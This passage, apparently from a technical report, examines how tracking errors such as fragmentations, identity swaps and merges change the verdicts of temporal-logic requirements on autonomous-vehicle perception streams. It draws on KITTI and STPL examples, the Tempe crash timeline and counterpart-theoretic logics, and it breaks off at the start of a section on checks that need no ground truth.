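Identity switches cluster where people cross paths, touch or hide one another. A pedestrian who emerges from behind somebody else near the kerb is therefore prone to a switch, and is also the sort of person a safety requirement is meant to protect. The scores don't reflect how much a switch matters for safety, so one on someone 40 metres away counts as much as one on someone 5 metres from the bumper.

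Results also vary widely between videos, which averages don't show. *DOA-SORT* (2026) scores 1.6 HOTA points higher than the older tracker OC-SORT on the DanceTrack validation videos overall, but does worse on 11 of the 25. On one video its IDF1 is only 42.5. The ranking of trackers also depends on the metric, since ByteTrack has fewer identity switches than DOA-SORT but more fragmentations.

A benchmark's rules may exclude the case that a requirement covers. MOT20 counts a person who leaves the view and returns as a new target, so its scores don't show whether a tracker would recognise them. It doesn't count people on bicycles or people who stand still throughout a video. MOT20 also reports how many people are "mostly tracked", meaning tracked for at least 80% of their time in view, even if their identifier changes in every frame.

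Results from one dataset may not hold on another. *Radar-Informed 3D Multi-Object Tracking under Adverse Conditions* (2026) reports that CenterPoint detectors have an average precision of 58% on nuScenes but 33% on TruckScenes, which includes more difficult weather and light. A tracker that uses the TruckScenes detections must bridge many more gaps between them.

Luiten and colleagues suggest that a driver-assistance system needs accurate detection above all, and that correct association over time may matter less. That is reasonable for the 5-metre rule about detections. For predicting where a pedestrian will go next, they consider it important that a track doesn't mix two people, but not that it stays unbroken for long. A cross-frame formula may need tracks that don't mix objects, tracks that stay unbroken, or both, depending on how it uses the identifier. An engineer can measure how often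 tracking errors change the formula's verdict by evaluating it twice on the same annotated recordings, once with the tracker's identifiers and once with the correct ones.

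## What each tracking error does to a formula's verdict

Some formulas have the same verdict whatever the tracker does with its identifiers. Suppose that somebody replaces the identifiers in a perception stream, frame by frame, but leaves the times, classes, confidences and boxes alone. The new identifiers in one frame need have nothing to do with those in the next. The only restriction is that two detections in the same frame must not get the same identifier. Then:

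*Relabelling the objects independently in each frame cannot change the verdict of a per-frame formula.*

### Proof of the relabelling result

Let $\pi_t$ map the old identifiers in frame $t$ to the new ones. This map is one-to-one because no two detections in a frame may share an identifier. If a variable holds identifier $k$, chosen in frame $s$ of the old stream, let it hold $\pi_s(k)$ in the new stream. The proof is by induction, showing first that the smallest parts of the formula have the same value in both streams, and then that every way of combining parts preserves this.

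- **Attributes.** In a per-frame formula, the monitor reads each object in the frame $s$ where the quantifier picked it. Either the variable is frozen, or the monitor is still at frame $s$. The detection $\pi_s(k)$ in the new stream has the same class, confidence and box as $k$ in the old one, so any condition on these attributes has the same value.
- **Equality.** A per-frame formula uses $a = b$ only for two objects picked in the same frame $s$. Since $\pi_s$ is one-to-one, $k = l$ exactly when $\pi_s(k) = \pi_s(l)$.
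- **Time limits.** These contain no identifiers.
- **"Not", "and" and "or".** If the parts have the same values in both streams, so does the whole.
- **Temporal operators.** The value of "always $\varphi$" depends only on the values of $\varphi$ in certain frames, and these are the same in both streams. The same goes for "eventually", "next", "until" and the past-time operators.
- **Quantifiers.** Where "for some object" or "for every object" has a term for identifier $k$ in the old stream, it has a term for $\pi_t(k)$ in the new one, with the same value.

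At frame 0 no variable has a value yet, so the verdicts for the two streams are equal.

The proof assumes that the formula doesn't mention a particular identifier, such as "object 7". It also assumes that the monitor reads a frozen variable in the frame where it was frozen, including when it tests whether the object is absent. STPL's pseudocode does this, but the preprint's written definition doesn't, so under that definition the result fails for formulas that use frozen attributes in later frames.

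If a tracker outputs exactly the detections it receives and never repeats an identifier within a frame, its output for each frame can differ from a perfect tracker's only in the identifiers assigned to the objects. A per-frame formula therefore has the same verdict as it would with a perfect tracker, even if the real tracker assigns identifiers at random. This doesn't hold if the tracker adds a detection, drops one or moves a box.

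Similar theorems exist for databases that change over time. *Verification of Relational Data-Centric Dynamic Systems with External Services* (2012) matches the objects in one such system with those in another and shows, for two logics, that matched systems satisfy the same formulas. In the first logic, a formula can refer to an object after it has left the database, so a match has to be permanent. In the second, more restricted logic, a formula can no longer refer to an object once it leaves, so a match has to last only while the object is present. Per-frame formulas are more restricted still, and the matching can change in every frame.

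In perception streams, the intermediate case covers a requirement that follows an object only until it first leaves the list. Such a requirement doesn't need re-identification, because its verdict is the same whether a returning object gets its old identifier or a new one.

### Cross-frame formulas can go either way

Take two frames with one pedestrian in each, and the formula "some object in this frame is also in the next":

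$$\exists a.\,\bigcirc\,\exists b.\,(a = b).$$

The formula is true if both identifiers are 7 and false if they are 7 and 12, even though the rest of the stream is the same.

But being per-frame is a sufficient condition for a stable verdict, not a necessary one. This cross-frame formula requires every object to stay at least 5 metres away from the moment it is first seen:

$$\Box\,\forall a.\,\Box\,\forall b.\,(b = a \Rightarrow d(b) \ge 5).$$

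The inner "always" includes the frame in which the quantifier binds $a$, so the formula checks every detection at least once. It is false exactly when some detection is nearer than 5 metres. It is therefore equivalent to the per-frame formula $\Box\,\forall b.\,d(b) \ge 5$, so relabelling cannot change its verdict.

A class guard can remove this protection. Suppose the requirement is that an object once classed as a pedestrian must stay clear from then on, whatever its later class:

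$$\Box\,\forall a.\,\big(C(a) = \text{pedestrian} \Rightarrow \Box\,\forall b.\,(b = a \Rightarrow d(b) \ge 5)\big).$$

In the invented stream, object 7 is a pedestrian in frame 0 and a cyclist 4.5 metres away in frame 2, so the formula is false. If the tracker gives the detection in frame 2 the new identifier 10, the formula becomes true, because object 10 is never a pedestrian. If both detections are of the same pedestrian, misclassified in frame 2, the new identifier hides a violation. If the detection in frame 2 is of a passing cyclist, the original verdict was a false alarm and the new identifier corrects it.

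### Five errors and four requirements

The next table compares the effects of five tracking errors on four requirements. The errors are:

- *Fragmentation*: one person's identifier changes to a new one partway through their path.
- *Swap*: two people exchange identifiers.
- *Merge*: one person goes out of sight, and the tracker continues their track, without a gap, on somebody who has just appeared.
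- *Duplicate track*: one person has two tracks at once, with the same box in each.
- *Reused identifier*: a new person gets the identifier of somebody who left at least one frame earlier.

The requirements are the "stays clear once seen" formula without a class guard and three others. In "leaves the crossing within 8 seconds", $\text{on}(a)$ means that object $a$ is on the pedestrian crossing:

$$\Box\,\forall a.\,\big(\text{on}(a) \Rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,8]}\,\neg\exists b.\,(b = a \wedge \text{on}(b))\big).$$

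The vehicle must stay at least 5 metres from anyone whose identifier has been in every frame for the past 2 seconds. The guard, "has been visible for 2 seconds", gives the vehicle time to react to new arrivals. The last requirement is that a recording contains at most 20 different people, which a program checks by counting identifiers.

A *false alarm* means that the formula is false although the people met the requirement, and a *missed violation* means the reverse.

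| Error | Stays clear once seen | Leaves the crossing within 8 s | Stays clear if visible for 2 s | At most 20 distinct people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | no effect | missed violation | missed violation or vacuous satisfaction | false alarm |
| Swap | no effect | false alarm or missed violation | false alarm or missed violation | no effect |
| Merge | no effect | false alarm | false alarm | missed violation |
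| Duplicate track | no effect | no effect | no effect | false alarm |
| Reused identifier | no effect | no effect | no effect | missed violation |

These effects don't always occur. For example, a swap between two people who are both standing far from the crossing changes nothing. The table also assumes the detector finds everyone in every frame. If it misses someone on the crossing for a single frame, the crossing formula counts that person as having left, even if the tracker then restores the right identifier.

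When someone stays on the crossing for 12 seconds and fragmentation changes their identifier after 6, each identifier is on the crossing for only 6 seconds, so the formula is true. If the formula instead required the person to be observed off the crossing within 8 seconds, the same error would cause false alarms, because the old identifier never appears on the pavement.

A swap can have either effect:

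| | Time on the crossing | Swap at | Identifier 1 on the crossing | Identifier 2 on the crossing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | P: 0–6 s, Q: 4–11 s | 5 s | 0–11 s | 4–6 s | false |
| Missed violation | P: 0–12 s, Q: never | 6 s | 0–6 s | 6–12 s | true |

P starts with identifier 1 and Q with identifier 2. In the false alarm, neither person stays longer than 7 seconds, but identifier 1 appears to stay for 11. In the missed violation, the tracker gives P's identifier to Q, who is waiting on the pavement, halfway through P's stay.

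For the 2-second guard, suppose a lone pedestrian is in view for 6 seconds and comes within 4 metres of the vehicle after 5 seconds. If the identifier changes every 1.5 seconds, no identifier lasts 2 seconds, so the guard is never true and the stream satisfies the formula vacuously. A single change after 4 seconds would also hide the violation, but the stream would not satisfy the formula vacuously, because the guard was true between seconds 2 and 4.

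A merge has the opposite effect on this guard. Suppose a person who has been in view for 3 seconds steps behind a pillar just as another person steps out from behind it, 4 metres from the vehicle. If the tracker gives the second person the first person's identifier, the guard is true immediately, and the formula is violated before the vehicle has had time to react.

When a tracker reuses an identifier for a new person, the gap between the two uses prevents false alarms. The guard requires the identifier to be in *every* frame for 2 seconds, so it becomes true only once the new person has been visible that long. If an engineer instead writes the guard as "first seen at least 2 seconds ago", reuse causes false alarms.

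A tracker that reuses identifiers may be working as specified. Some driving simulators exchange data in the Open Simulation Interface format. According to its *osi3::Identifier Struct Reference*, a simulated object's identifier must stay stable for the object's lifetime. The simulator may reuse the value only if the available numbers run out and nothing has used it for several time steps. These rules don't apply to identifiers from a sensor's own tracking, which follow the sensor's specification. A formula that works on the simulator's identifiers may therefore fail on a simulated sensor's.

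Duplicate tracks are the only error in the table that can also affect per-frame formulas, because a duplicate adds a row to the frame. For example, the STPL requirement that two different objects have the same class at some point is satisfied as soon as one pedestrian has two tracks. The relabelling result doesn't apply, because relabelling can't turn one detection into two.

### Counts that are right by accident

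If the formula sets a minimum number of people instead of a maximum, the false alarms and missed violations in the last column swap. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. If 20 people walk past, and the tracker splits three of their paths in two and merges three other pairs of paths, it still outputs 20 identifiers. *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, warns of a similar problem, in which the total is correct even though the tracker missed one object, because it counted another twice.

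*Experimental study on surveillance video-based indoor occupancy measurement with occupant-centric control* (2026) measures identity switches and fragmentations alongside the usual occupancy errors, noting that both can distort a count of unique identifiers even when detection in each frame looks acceptable.

The number of identity switches alone is not enough to predict the error in a count, partly because papers use the term for different errors. *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) uses it for tracks whose detections have become mixed, as when two tracks swap identities, which leaves the count unchanged. *Globally Consistent Multi-People Tracking using Motion Patterns* (2016) uses it for both merges and fragmentations, which change the count in opposite directions.

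### Crossings that disappear

Counting people who cross a line is also a cross-frame task, because the same track has to appear on one side of the line and then on the other. A fragmentation or swap at the line can therefore make the count miss a crossing. For example, if two people walking in opposite directions meet at the line and the tracker swaps their identifiers, each track returns to the side it started on, and neither crossing is counted.

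He, Yu and Wong (2026), in *GateTrace*, measured how often crossings go missing. In videos of stadium tunnels, they had seen tracks break and switch between people while crossings disappeared from the count. They then derived a list of real crossings from MOT20's crowd videos, whose annotations follow each person. They required each reported crossing to match a real one in person, direction, time and position.

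On the first two videos, three trackers that shared one detector found 98–99% of crossings by people who were at least 75% visible, but only 39–47% of crossings by people who were less than 25% visible. On two other videos, the figures were 93–97% and 19–33%. A fourth tracker, BASE, whose settings had been fitted to MOT20, did better but still missed more than a fifth of the low-visibility crossings across all four videos combined.

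Much of this loss begins with the detector. One tracker found 99 of the 180 low-visibility crossings in the first two videos when it used detected boxes, and 173 when the researchers gave it the annotated boxes instead. Missing or badly placed boxes therefore account for most of the crossings it missed, though some of these box errors probably caused misses by breaking tracks.

He and colleagues loosened the rule for what counts as a crossing by removing all the later checks on BASE's possible crossings in the first two videos. This recovered few of the missing crossings, and the share of BASE's reports that matched a real crossing fell from about 96% to 77%. In many of the missed cases, the tracks contained no movement from one side to the other, so a looser rule could not detect the crossing.

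A missing crossing matters for requirements that use it in the guard, such as "anyone who enters through this gate must leave within an hour". If a person's entry is missing from the data, the formula requires nothing of that person. This disproportionately leaves out people in the densest parts of the crowd, where others block the camera's view.

### Six KITTI frames with mixed identifiers

The KITTI sample in the STPL paper is small enough that each error can be traced by hand. The table below sorts its detections by position instead of identifier, and this sorting is inferred from the boxes. Each cell gives the identifier and the left and right edges of the box in pixels. The table leaves out the car on the left that looks parked and the doubtful car in frame 3.

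| Frame | Cyclist | Left pedestrian | Right pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2: 479–690 | 3: 522–632 | 4: 861–954 |
| 1 | 2: 493–699 | – | 3: 877–972 |
| 2 | 2: 511–724 (classed as pedestrian) | – | 3: 911–1001 |
| 3 | 2: 493–705 | 3: 541–649 | 5: 938–998 |
| 4 | – | 2: 551–658 | – |
| 5 | 2: 506–695 | 3: 552–669 | – |

Identifier 3 moves from the left pedestrian to the right one between frames 0 and 1. In frame 3 it is back on the left pedestrian, and the right pedestrian gets a third identifier, 5.

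Identifier 2 changes class from cyclist to pedestrian twice, for different reasons. In frame 2, its box is still wide and has an intersection over union of 0.76 with its box in frame 1, so the box shows the same cyclist and the classifier is wrong. In frame 4, the box is about half as wide. It has an intersection over union of 0.82 with the left pedestrian's box in frame 3 but only 0.43 with the cyclist's, so the classifier is right and the identifier has moved to another person.

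Both changes count as the same kind of violation of the formula for "no object changes class". Correcting the class in frame 2 would leave the formula false because of frame 4, and that remaining violation would be a false alarm about the classifier. Correcting only the identifiers would leave just the violation in frame 2, which is the real classification error.

With the printed identifiers, nine pairs of frames violate the formula because an identifier has a different class in each frame. Four of these pairs involve the cyclist's wrong class in frame 2. The other five are due to the identifiers, which match different objects. Four of those five involve frame 4, and one compares the right pedestrian in frame 0 with the doubtful car in frame 3, which both have identifier 4. The formula also misses a mismatch between frames 2 and 4, where identifier 2 refers first to the misclassified cyclist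 and then to the real pedestrian, because both are classified as pedestrians.

A verdict can also be correct while the violation is attributed to the wrong person. Another STPL requirement is that each newly detected object must still be there in the next two frames, if these come within a second. Hekmatnejad and colleagues report that the sample violates it. According to the printed identifiers, object 4 disappears after frame 0, but this is the pedestrian on the right, whom the detector finds in each of the next three frames. The pedestrian on the left has no box in frames 1 and 2 but passes the check because identifier 3 is still in the list, assigned to somebody else.

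The limit on falling confidence is similar. At the end of the recording, the formula reports a violation after wrongly comparing the left pedestrian's confidence with the cyclist's. The verdict is still right, because the left pedestrian's own confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.68, which exceeds the permitted 10% drop.

### A reappearance rule that never applied

The STPL paper includes one requirement intended to test the tracker itself. Under Requirement 11, an object that disappears from the right of the image can reappear only from the right during the next second. The requirement's guard holds when the object moves to the right between two consecutive frames, its left edge ends up in the last quarter of the image, and its identifier is missing from the frame after that. At the paper's assumed image width of 1,100 pixels, the last quarter begins at pixel 825.

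The right pedestrian does all of this. The left edge of its box moves from 911 to 938 between frames 2 and 3, and it has no box in frame 4. But its identifier changes from 3 to 5 between frames 2 and 3. Object 3 therefore appears to jump left, from 911 to 541, and object 5 exists for only one frame, so neither object meets the guard.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues note that the mixed identifiers make the positions inconsistent and keep the precondition from holding in cases where it should. With the printed identifiers, the sample therefore satisfies the requirement only vacuously. With the correct identifiers, it would still satisfy the requirement, because the right pedestrian doesn't reappear before the recording ends, but the formula would have tested a real disappearance.

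The tracking error turned off a check that was meant to expose bad tracking. The sample's identifiers were assigned by hand, so the sample can't show how often this happens in practice, although the researchers attribute the confusion to a tracking algorithm.

### Lost history in the Tempe crash

In the KITTI sample, a wrong identifier looks like a wrong class. The reverse happened in the 2018 Tempe crash, where changes of class had the effect of a tracking error. According to the NTSB report, Uber's system predicted an object's path from its typical goal, such as following a lane, and its *tracking history*, the positions where the system had already detected it. When the class changed, the system no longer used the earlier positions, in effect treating the pedestrian as a new object.

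The table gives the main steps, with "other" meaning an unknown object.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Tracking history | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | first detection | none |
| 5.2 | other (lidar) | unavailable | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | unavailable | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | used | along the left lane |
| 3.8–2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | lost at each change | stationary or along the left lane |
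| 2.6 | bicycle | unavailable | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | used | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | unavailable | stationary, partly in the vehicle's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | unavailable | in the vehicle's lane |

She was walking across the road the whole time, but the system never predicted that path. Whenever her classification stayed the same for a moment, the system could use her history again, though only a fraction of a second of it. It combined that history with the goal of a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the lane beside the test vehicle.

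The timeline lists classes and paths but not the identifiers that a monitor's verdict would depend on. If she kept one identifier, the formula for "no object changes class" would have become false at least 4.2 seconds before impact. If the system gave her a new identifier with each new class, it would have fragmented her track even though the sensors never lost her. Every track would then have had exactly one class, and the formula would have stayed true until the crash. The guard "has been visible for 2 seconds" would never have become true, because no class lasted longer than 1.2 seconds.

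After the crash, Uber changed the system so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the object's class changes. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software classed the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time to avoid her. But the new software could also predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, which the old version could not, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the history. Besides the failure in path prediction, the system held back its braking for a second after it recognised the emergency, and the safety operator was looking down for most of the last six seconds.

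## What it means to be the same object at a later time

STPL treats two detections as the same object when their identifiers match. Logicians have other accounts of sameness over time, some of which can change whether a formula holds on the same stream. Gadducci and Trotta (2021), in *A Presheaf Semantics for Quantified Temporal Logics*, describe a system that alternates between two states, only one of which contains an item $i$. Either the system repeatedly destroys and recreates $i$, or it repeatedly gives the name $i$ to something new. Similarly, if identifier 7 vanishes from a perception stream for one frame, it may refer to the same object or a new one when it returns.

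### One domain, or one for each moment

A logic with "every" and "some" needs a *domain*, the set of objects these words range over. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic*, the domain can be the same at every moment or vary freely. Alternatively, it can grow without ever shrinking, if past objects stay in it, or shrink without ever growing, if future objects are in it from the start and objects leave when they cease to exist. A *presentist* quantifier covers the objects that exist at the current moment, while an *eternalist* one covers all past, present and future objects. "Every human is born after 1888" is true if "every" covers only people now alive, but false if it covers everyone who has ever lived.

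STPL's quantifier is presentist, ranging only over the objects listed in the current frame. The philosopher Arthur Prior pointed out in 1957 that, under such a quantifier, even if everything that exists now will always have some property, things that come into existence later may lack it. Pedestrian 9, who first appears in frame 3 of the invented stream, is an example. *In Defence of the Barcan Formula* replies that quantifiers need not be read this way, because "every" can range over all past, present and future individuals.

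For a finished recording, this is easy to arrange. Let $U$ be the set of all identifiers in the file, and let $E(id)$ mean that $id$ is in the current frame. Then

$$\forall id \in U.\,\Box\,(E(id) \Rightarrow \varphi(id)) \quad\text{is equivalent to}\quad \Box\,\forall id.\,\varphi(id),$$

where the quantifier on the right is STPL's. Both formulas check every row of the table, including those for pedestrian 9. A live monitor can't list $U$ in advance because it doesn't know which identifiers are still to come. A deeper objection to a fixed domain of identifiers is that it contains tracks and not people, so one person with a fragmented track counts as several individuals.

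### This pedestrian, or whoever is nearest then

A name normally refers to the same individual at every moment, but a description can refer to different individuals at different times. In the encyclopedia's example, it is true that the Pope has been the sovereign of Vatican City since 1929, but false that Jorge Mario Bergoglio has been.

"The nearest pedestrian" is a description of this kind. Suppose that two pedestrians are at these distances from the vehicle:

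| | Frame 0 | Frame 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian 1 | 6 m | 9 m |
| Pedestrian 2 | 10 m | 4 m |

At frame 0, "the nearest pedestrian will be at least 5 metres away in the next frame" has two readings. With $N(a)$ for "$a$ is the nearest pedestrian", they are

$$\text{de re:}\quad \exists a.\,(N(a) \wedge \bigcirc\,d(a) \ge 5), \qquad \text{de dicto:}\quad \bigcirc\,\exists a.\,(N(a) \wedge d(a) \ge 5).$$

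The *de re* reading refers to the pedestrian picked out now, pedestrian 1, who is 9 metres away in the next frame, so it is true. The *de dicto* reading refers to whoever is nearest in the next frame, which is pedestrian 2 at 4 metres, so it is false.

For this distance rule, the de dicto reading implies the de re one as long as pedestrian 1 stays in the list, because no pedestrian is closer than the nearest one. This implication does not hold for most other properties. If pedestrian 1 is on the road in frame 1 and pedestrian 2 is on the pavement, "the nearest pedestrian will be on the pavement" is true de dicto but false de re.

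"Let the pedestrian who is crossing finish" is a de re requirement, whereas "don't start until the crossing is empty" is de dicto. Only the de re formula is cross-frame, so in the distance example, swapping the two pedestrians' identifiers would make it false but would not change the truth value of the de dicto formula.

### Lewis's counterparts

Both readings still assume that an individual at one moment either is or isn't identical to an individual at another. David Lewis (1968), in *Counterpart Theory and Quantified Modal Logic*, gave up the corresponding assumption about possible worlds, the alternative ways things could have been. In his theory, nothing exists in more than one world, so you exist only in the actual one. Other worlds may contain *counterparts* of you, things that resemble you closely and do so more than anything else in their world. You could have been a sailor if some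 counterpart of yours is a sailor, and you are necessarily human if all of them are human.

Because the counterpart relation rests on resemblance, Lewis put few restrictions on it. You may have no counterpart in a world where nothing is much like you. You may have two in a world with twins who resemble you equally, and two people may share a counterpart. A counterpart of your counterpart may be too unlike you to be your counterpart.

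Lewis was writing about possibility when he remarked that the sameness between you and your counterparts is "no more a literal identity than the sameness between you today and you tomorrow". Other philosophers have since applied counterpart theory to time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterpart-theoretic Semantics for Quantified Modal Logic* mentions fission, in which one thing becomes two, and fusion, in which two become one, as cases where allowing an object several counterparts may help.

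Ordinary identity is a special case of this theory. According to the encyclopedia, if the relation divides all individuals into groups, with exactly one member of each group in every world, the result is equivalent to the standard logic with a constant domain. Matching identifiers groups the objects in a perception stream in almost the same way, except that a group may have no member in some frames.

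### A temporal logic with counterparts

Gadducci, Laretto and Trotta (2023), in *Specification and verification of a linear-time temporal logic for graph transformation*, use counterparts in a logic called QLTL, short for quantified linear temporal logic. They formalised it in the proof assistant Agda, which checks proofs by computer. Their *counterpart model* is a triple $\langle W, D, \mathcal{C} \rangle$:

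- $W$ is a non-empty set of worlds, which here are the states of a system.
- $D$ assigns to each world $\omega$ a directed graph $D(\omega)$, made up of nodes and edges.
- $\mathcal{C}$ assigns to each pair of worlds $\omega, \omega'$ a set of relations between the elements of $D(\omega)$ and those of $D(\omega')$. Each relation is one possible step from $\omega$ to $\omega'$, and it must respect the graph structure, so an edge can have a counterpart only if its end nodes have matching ones.

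A step destroys a node if the node has no counterpart afterwards, duplicates it if it has two, and merges two nodes if they have the same counterpart.

Along a run of the system with steps $C_0, C_1, C_2, \dots$, the clause for "next" asks for *some* counterpart. With one variable, whose current value is the object $a$, it reads

$$\mathsf{O}\,\varphi \text{ holds for } a \iff \text{for some } b \text{ with } (a,b) \in C_0,\ \varphi \text{ holds for } b \text{ one step later.}$$

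A second operator, *next-forall*, asks for *every* counterpart:

$$\mathsf{A}\,\varphi \text{ holds for } a \iff \text{for every } b \text{ with } (a,b) \in C_0,\ \varphi \text{ holds for } b \text{ one step later.}$$

If $a$ has no counterpart, $\mathsf{O}\,\varphi$ is false and $\mathsf{A}\,\varphi$ is vacuously true. The logic needs both operators because "not $\mathsf{O}\,\varphi$" means the same as "$\mathsf{A}$ not $\varphi$".

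Gadducci and colleagues use QLTL for changing graphs and don't discuss trackers, so applying it to a perception stream goes beyond their claims. In the simplest version, each frame is a world, each detection is a node, there are no edges, and a single relation $C_t$ connects frame $t$ to frame $t+1$. The obvious choice for $C_t$ links detections with the same identifier. That relation can represent an object's disappearance but not a split or a merge, because no frame contains the same identifier twice. The links for splits and merges have to come from a tracker that reports them, or from a geometric rule, such as linking any two boxes that overlap by at least 30%.

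### When track 7 becomes 7 and 12

Suppose two pedestrians walk so close together that the detector draws one box around them, which the tracker labels 7. In the next frame they have moved apart, and the tracker labels one of them 7 and the other 12. If the tracker also reports the split, $C_0$ contains the pairs $(7,7)$ and $(7,12)$. The table gives the value of "the next 7 is clear", where "clear" means at least 5 metres away.

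| Next frame | Identifier 7 is clear | Some counterpart is clear ($\mathsf{O}$) | Every counterpart is clear ($\mathsf{A}$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 at 8 m, no split | true | true | true |
| 7 at 8 m and 12 at 4 m | true | true | false |
| 7 at 4 m and 12 at 8 m | false | true | false |
| neither 7 nor 12 | false | false | true |

The two rows with a split describe the same scene with the labels exchanged. The identifier verdict changes with the labels, although neither person has a better claim to the old number. The counterpart verdicts stay the same. If the vehicle must keep clear of people, "every counterpart" is the right choice, because "some counterpart" can be satisfied by one person while the other is 4 metres from the vehicle.

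"Always" needs more care. In QLTL it requires some counterpart to satisfy the condition at each step, but not the same line of descent throughout. Suppose that the pedestrians walk on for another frame:

| | Frame 0 | Frame 1 | Frame 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 m | 8 m | 4 m |
| 12 | – | 4 m | 8 m |

Over these three frames, "7 is always clear" is true because detection 7 is clear in frame 1 and detection 12 is clear in frame 2, even though both pedestrians come within 4 metres of the vehicle. Many monitors evaluate "always $\varphi$" by checking $\varphi$ now and "always $\varphi$" in the next frame. That shortcut returns false here, because neither detection in frame 1 is clear in both remaining frames. Gadducci and colleagues prove that such shortcuts fail in general if objects can be duplicated, but work if each object has at most one counterpart after a step.

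The safer formula is $\neg\Diamond\,(d < 5)$, "no counterpart ever comes closer than 5 metres", which is false for these pedestrians. It also handles the end of a recording better. Gadducci and colleagues suggest treating a finite run as an infinite one that ends in an empty graph. No object has a counterpart in that graph, so "7 is always clear" would be false on every finite recording.

Formulas with two objects create another problem. Let $x$ be pedestrian 7 and $y$ be pedestrian 9, and let $\mathsf{A}$ require both to be clear in the next frame. If 9 disappears, there is no pair of counterparts to check, so the formula is vacuously true even if 7 is 2 metres away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same effect in Lewis's theory, where "necessarily, $a$ is $F$ and $b$ is $G$" doesn't imply "necessarily, $a$ is $F$". In QLTL, even a quantified variable that the formula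 never uses can have this effect. Gadducci and colleagues mention an alternative definition that follows only the variables occurring in the formula. With that definition, an engineer can avoid the problem by writing a separate $\mathsf{A}$ for each pedestrian.

### A one-frame gap

Now suppose that the detector finds pedestrian 7 in frame 0, misses them in frame 1 and finds them again in frame 2, where the tracker restores the identifier. STPL looks up 7 in frame 2 and finds it. QLTL gets from frame 0 to frame 2 by composing the two steps:

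$$C_0;C_1 = \{(a,c) \mid (a,b) \in C_0 \text{ and } (b,c) \in C_1 \text{ for some } b\}.$$

Since frame 1 has no detection to serve as $b$, the composed relation contains no pair that begins with 7. Every longer composition passes through frame 1 too, so pedestrian 7 has no counterpart in any later frame. The table shows how this affects "two frames from now, 7 is clear".

| Frame 2 | Identifier 7 is clear | Some counterpart ($\mathsf{O}\,\mathsf{O}$) | Every counterpart ($\mathsf{A}\,\mathsf{A}$) |
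|---|---|---|---|
| 7 returns at 8 m | true | false | true |
| 7 returns at 4 m | false | false | true |

The verdicts in the counterpart columns no longer depend on where the pedestrian is.

Gadducci and Trotta work through their two-state example in the same way and find that item $i$ has no counterpart after two steps, even though the system has returned to the state that contains it. They consider this correct because they are concerned with systems that create and delete components, where an item that comes back under an old name should count as a new one. Treating the item as new is also right when a tracker gives a departed pedestrian's number to somebody else. It is usually wrong when the track has a gap of 0.04 seconds, because the same pedestrian is still there.

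If a formula starts with "always, for every", the damage is no worse than that of a fragmentation, because the quantifier binds pedestrian 7 again in frame 2 as a new object.

One remedy is to leave a placeholder in the frame where the detection is missing. The counterpart frames that Gadducci and Trotta describe allow this, because each world has an *outer domain* of objects one can sensibly talk about there and an *inner domain* of objects that actually exist there. For a perception stream, the inner domain could hold the current detections, and the outer domain could also hold lost tracks. Pedestrian 7 would then link to a placeholder in frame 1, which would link to the detection in frame 2. SceneFlow similarly keeps the vertex of an entity that is out of view. The engineer still has to decide how long a placeholder lasts, and ordinary quantifiers must skip it because it has no measured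 position.

The other remedy is to link frames 0 and 2 directly, for instance by comparing the pedestrian's appearance. Lewis's relation allows this because it doesn't require a chain of counterparts through the frames in between. *First-Order Modal Logic via Logical Categories* (2025) provides a suitable formal setting, in which counterpart relations run along the edges of a graph of moments and don't have to compose. But then "in the next frame, in the next frame" and "two frames from now" can give different results, which most engineers wouldn't expect.

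### Choosing an account for perceived objects

Identifier equality keeps the logic simple. If $a = b$ now, then $a = b$ in every frame, and different objects stay different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the failure of both principles among the features of counterpart theory that its critics consider deviant. The criticism is reasonable for physical objects, since two pedestrians never become one. But both principles are false for detections, because a detector often draws one box around two people and later gives each person a separate box.

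Counterparts help most when detections merge and then separate. Suppose pedestrians 1 and 2 merge into one box and then separate into detections 3 and 4. A tracker that restores the original identifiers may assign them to the wrong people, and every formula about pedestrian 1 is then evaluated on the wrong person. A counterpart relation can link both 1 and 2 to both 3 and 4, because the boxes don't show which person is which. The formula "every counterpart of 1 stays clear" then checks both people, so it always covers the right one, though it may raise a false alarm about the other.

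With two variables, the counterpart relation lets 3 be the counterpart of both pedestrians 1 and 2 at once, so "every pair of counterparts consists of two different people" is false. The encyclopedia describes a remedy that replaces the single relation with several one-to-one relations. Here, one relation links 1 to 3 and 2 to 4, and the other links 1 to 4 and 2 to 3, so the two people stay different under both.

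*Distributed First Order Logic* (Ghidini and Serafini, 2017) gives a further reason to work with relations between lists instead of a shared set of individuals. Ghidini and Serafini describe two observers who look at a box of balls from different sides, each seeing some balls that the other can't. They argue that often no complete description of the scene exists, only the partial views and the constraints between them. Their logic therefore gives each observer a separate domain and links the domains by relations that they compare to Lewis's counterparts. A vehicle's camera and lidar are in much the same position, although the paper doesn't discuss sensors.

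A counterpart relation does not correct errors that the tracker fails to flag. If the tracker swaps two pedestrians and reports no uncertainty, its counterpart relation is one-to-one and contains the same mistake as its identifiers, so both accounts give the same wrong verdict. A relation that links overlapping boxes can also link too many people. In a queue where each person's box overlaps both their own box and the box of the person ahead in the next frame, someone at the back has 11 counterparts after ten frames, so "Every counterpart stays clear" becomes a rule about a large part of the queue. A relation based on overlap therefore suits requirements that follow an object for a few frames, but not those that follow it for a minute.

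## Formulas that test the tracker or avoid its identifiers

The boxes in a perception stream provide evidence about identity that doesn't depend on the tracker, such as the sudden jump of identifier 3 across the KITTI image. Engineers can use this evidence in formulas that catch tracking errors without ground-truth labels, or they can write requirements that never use the identifiers.

### Three checks that need no ground truth

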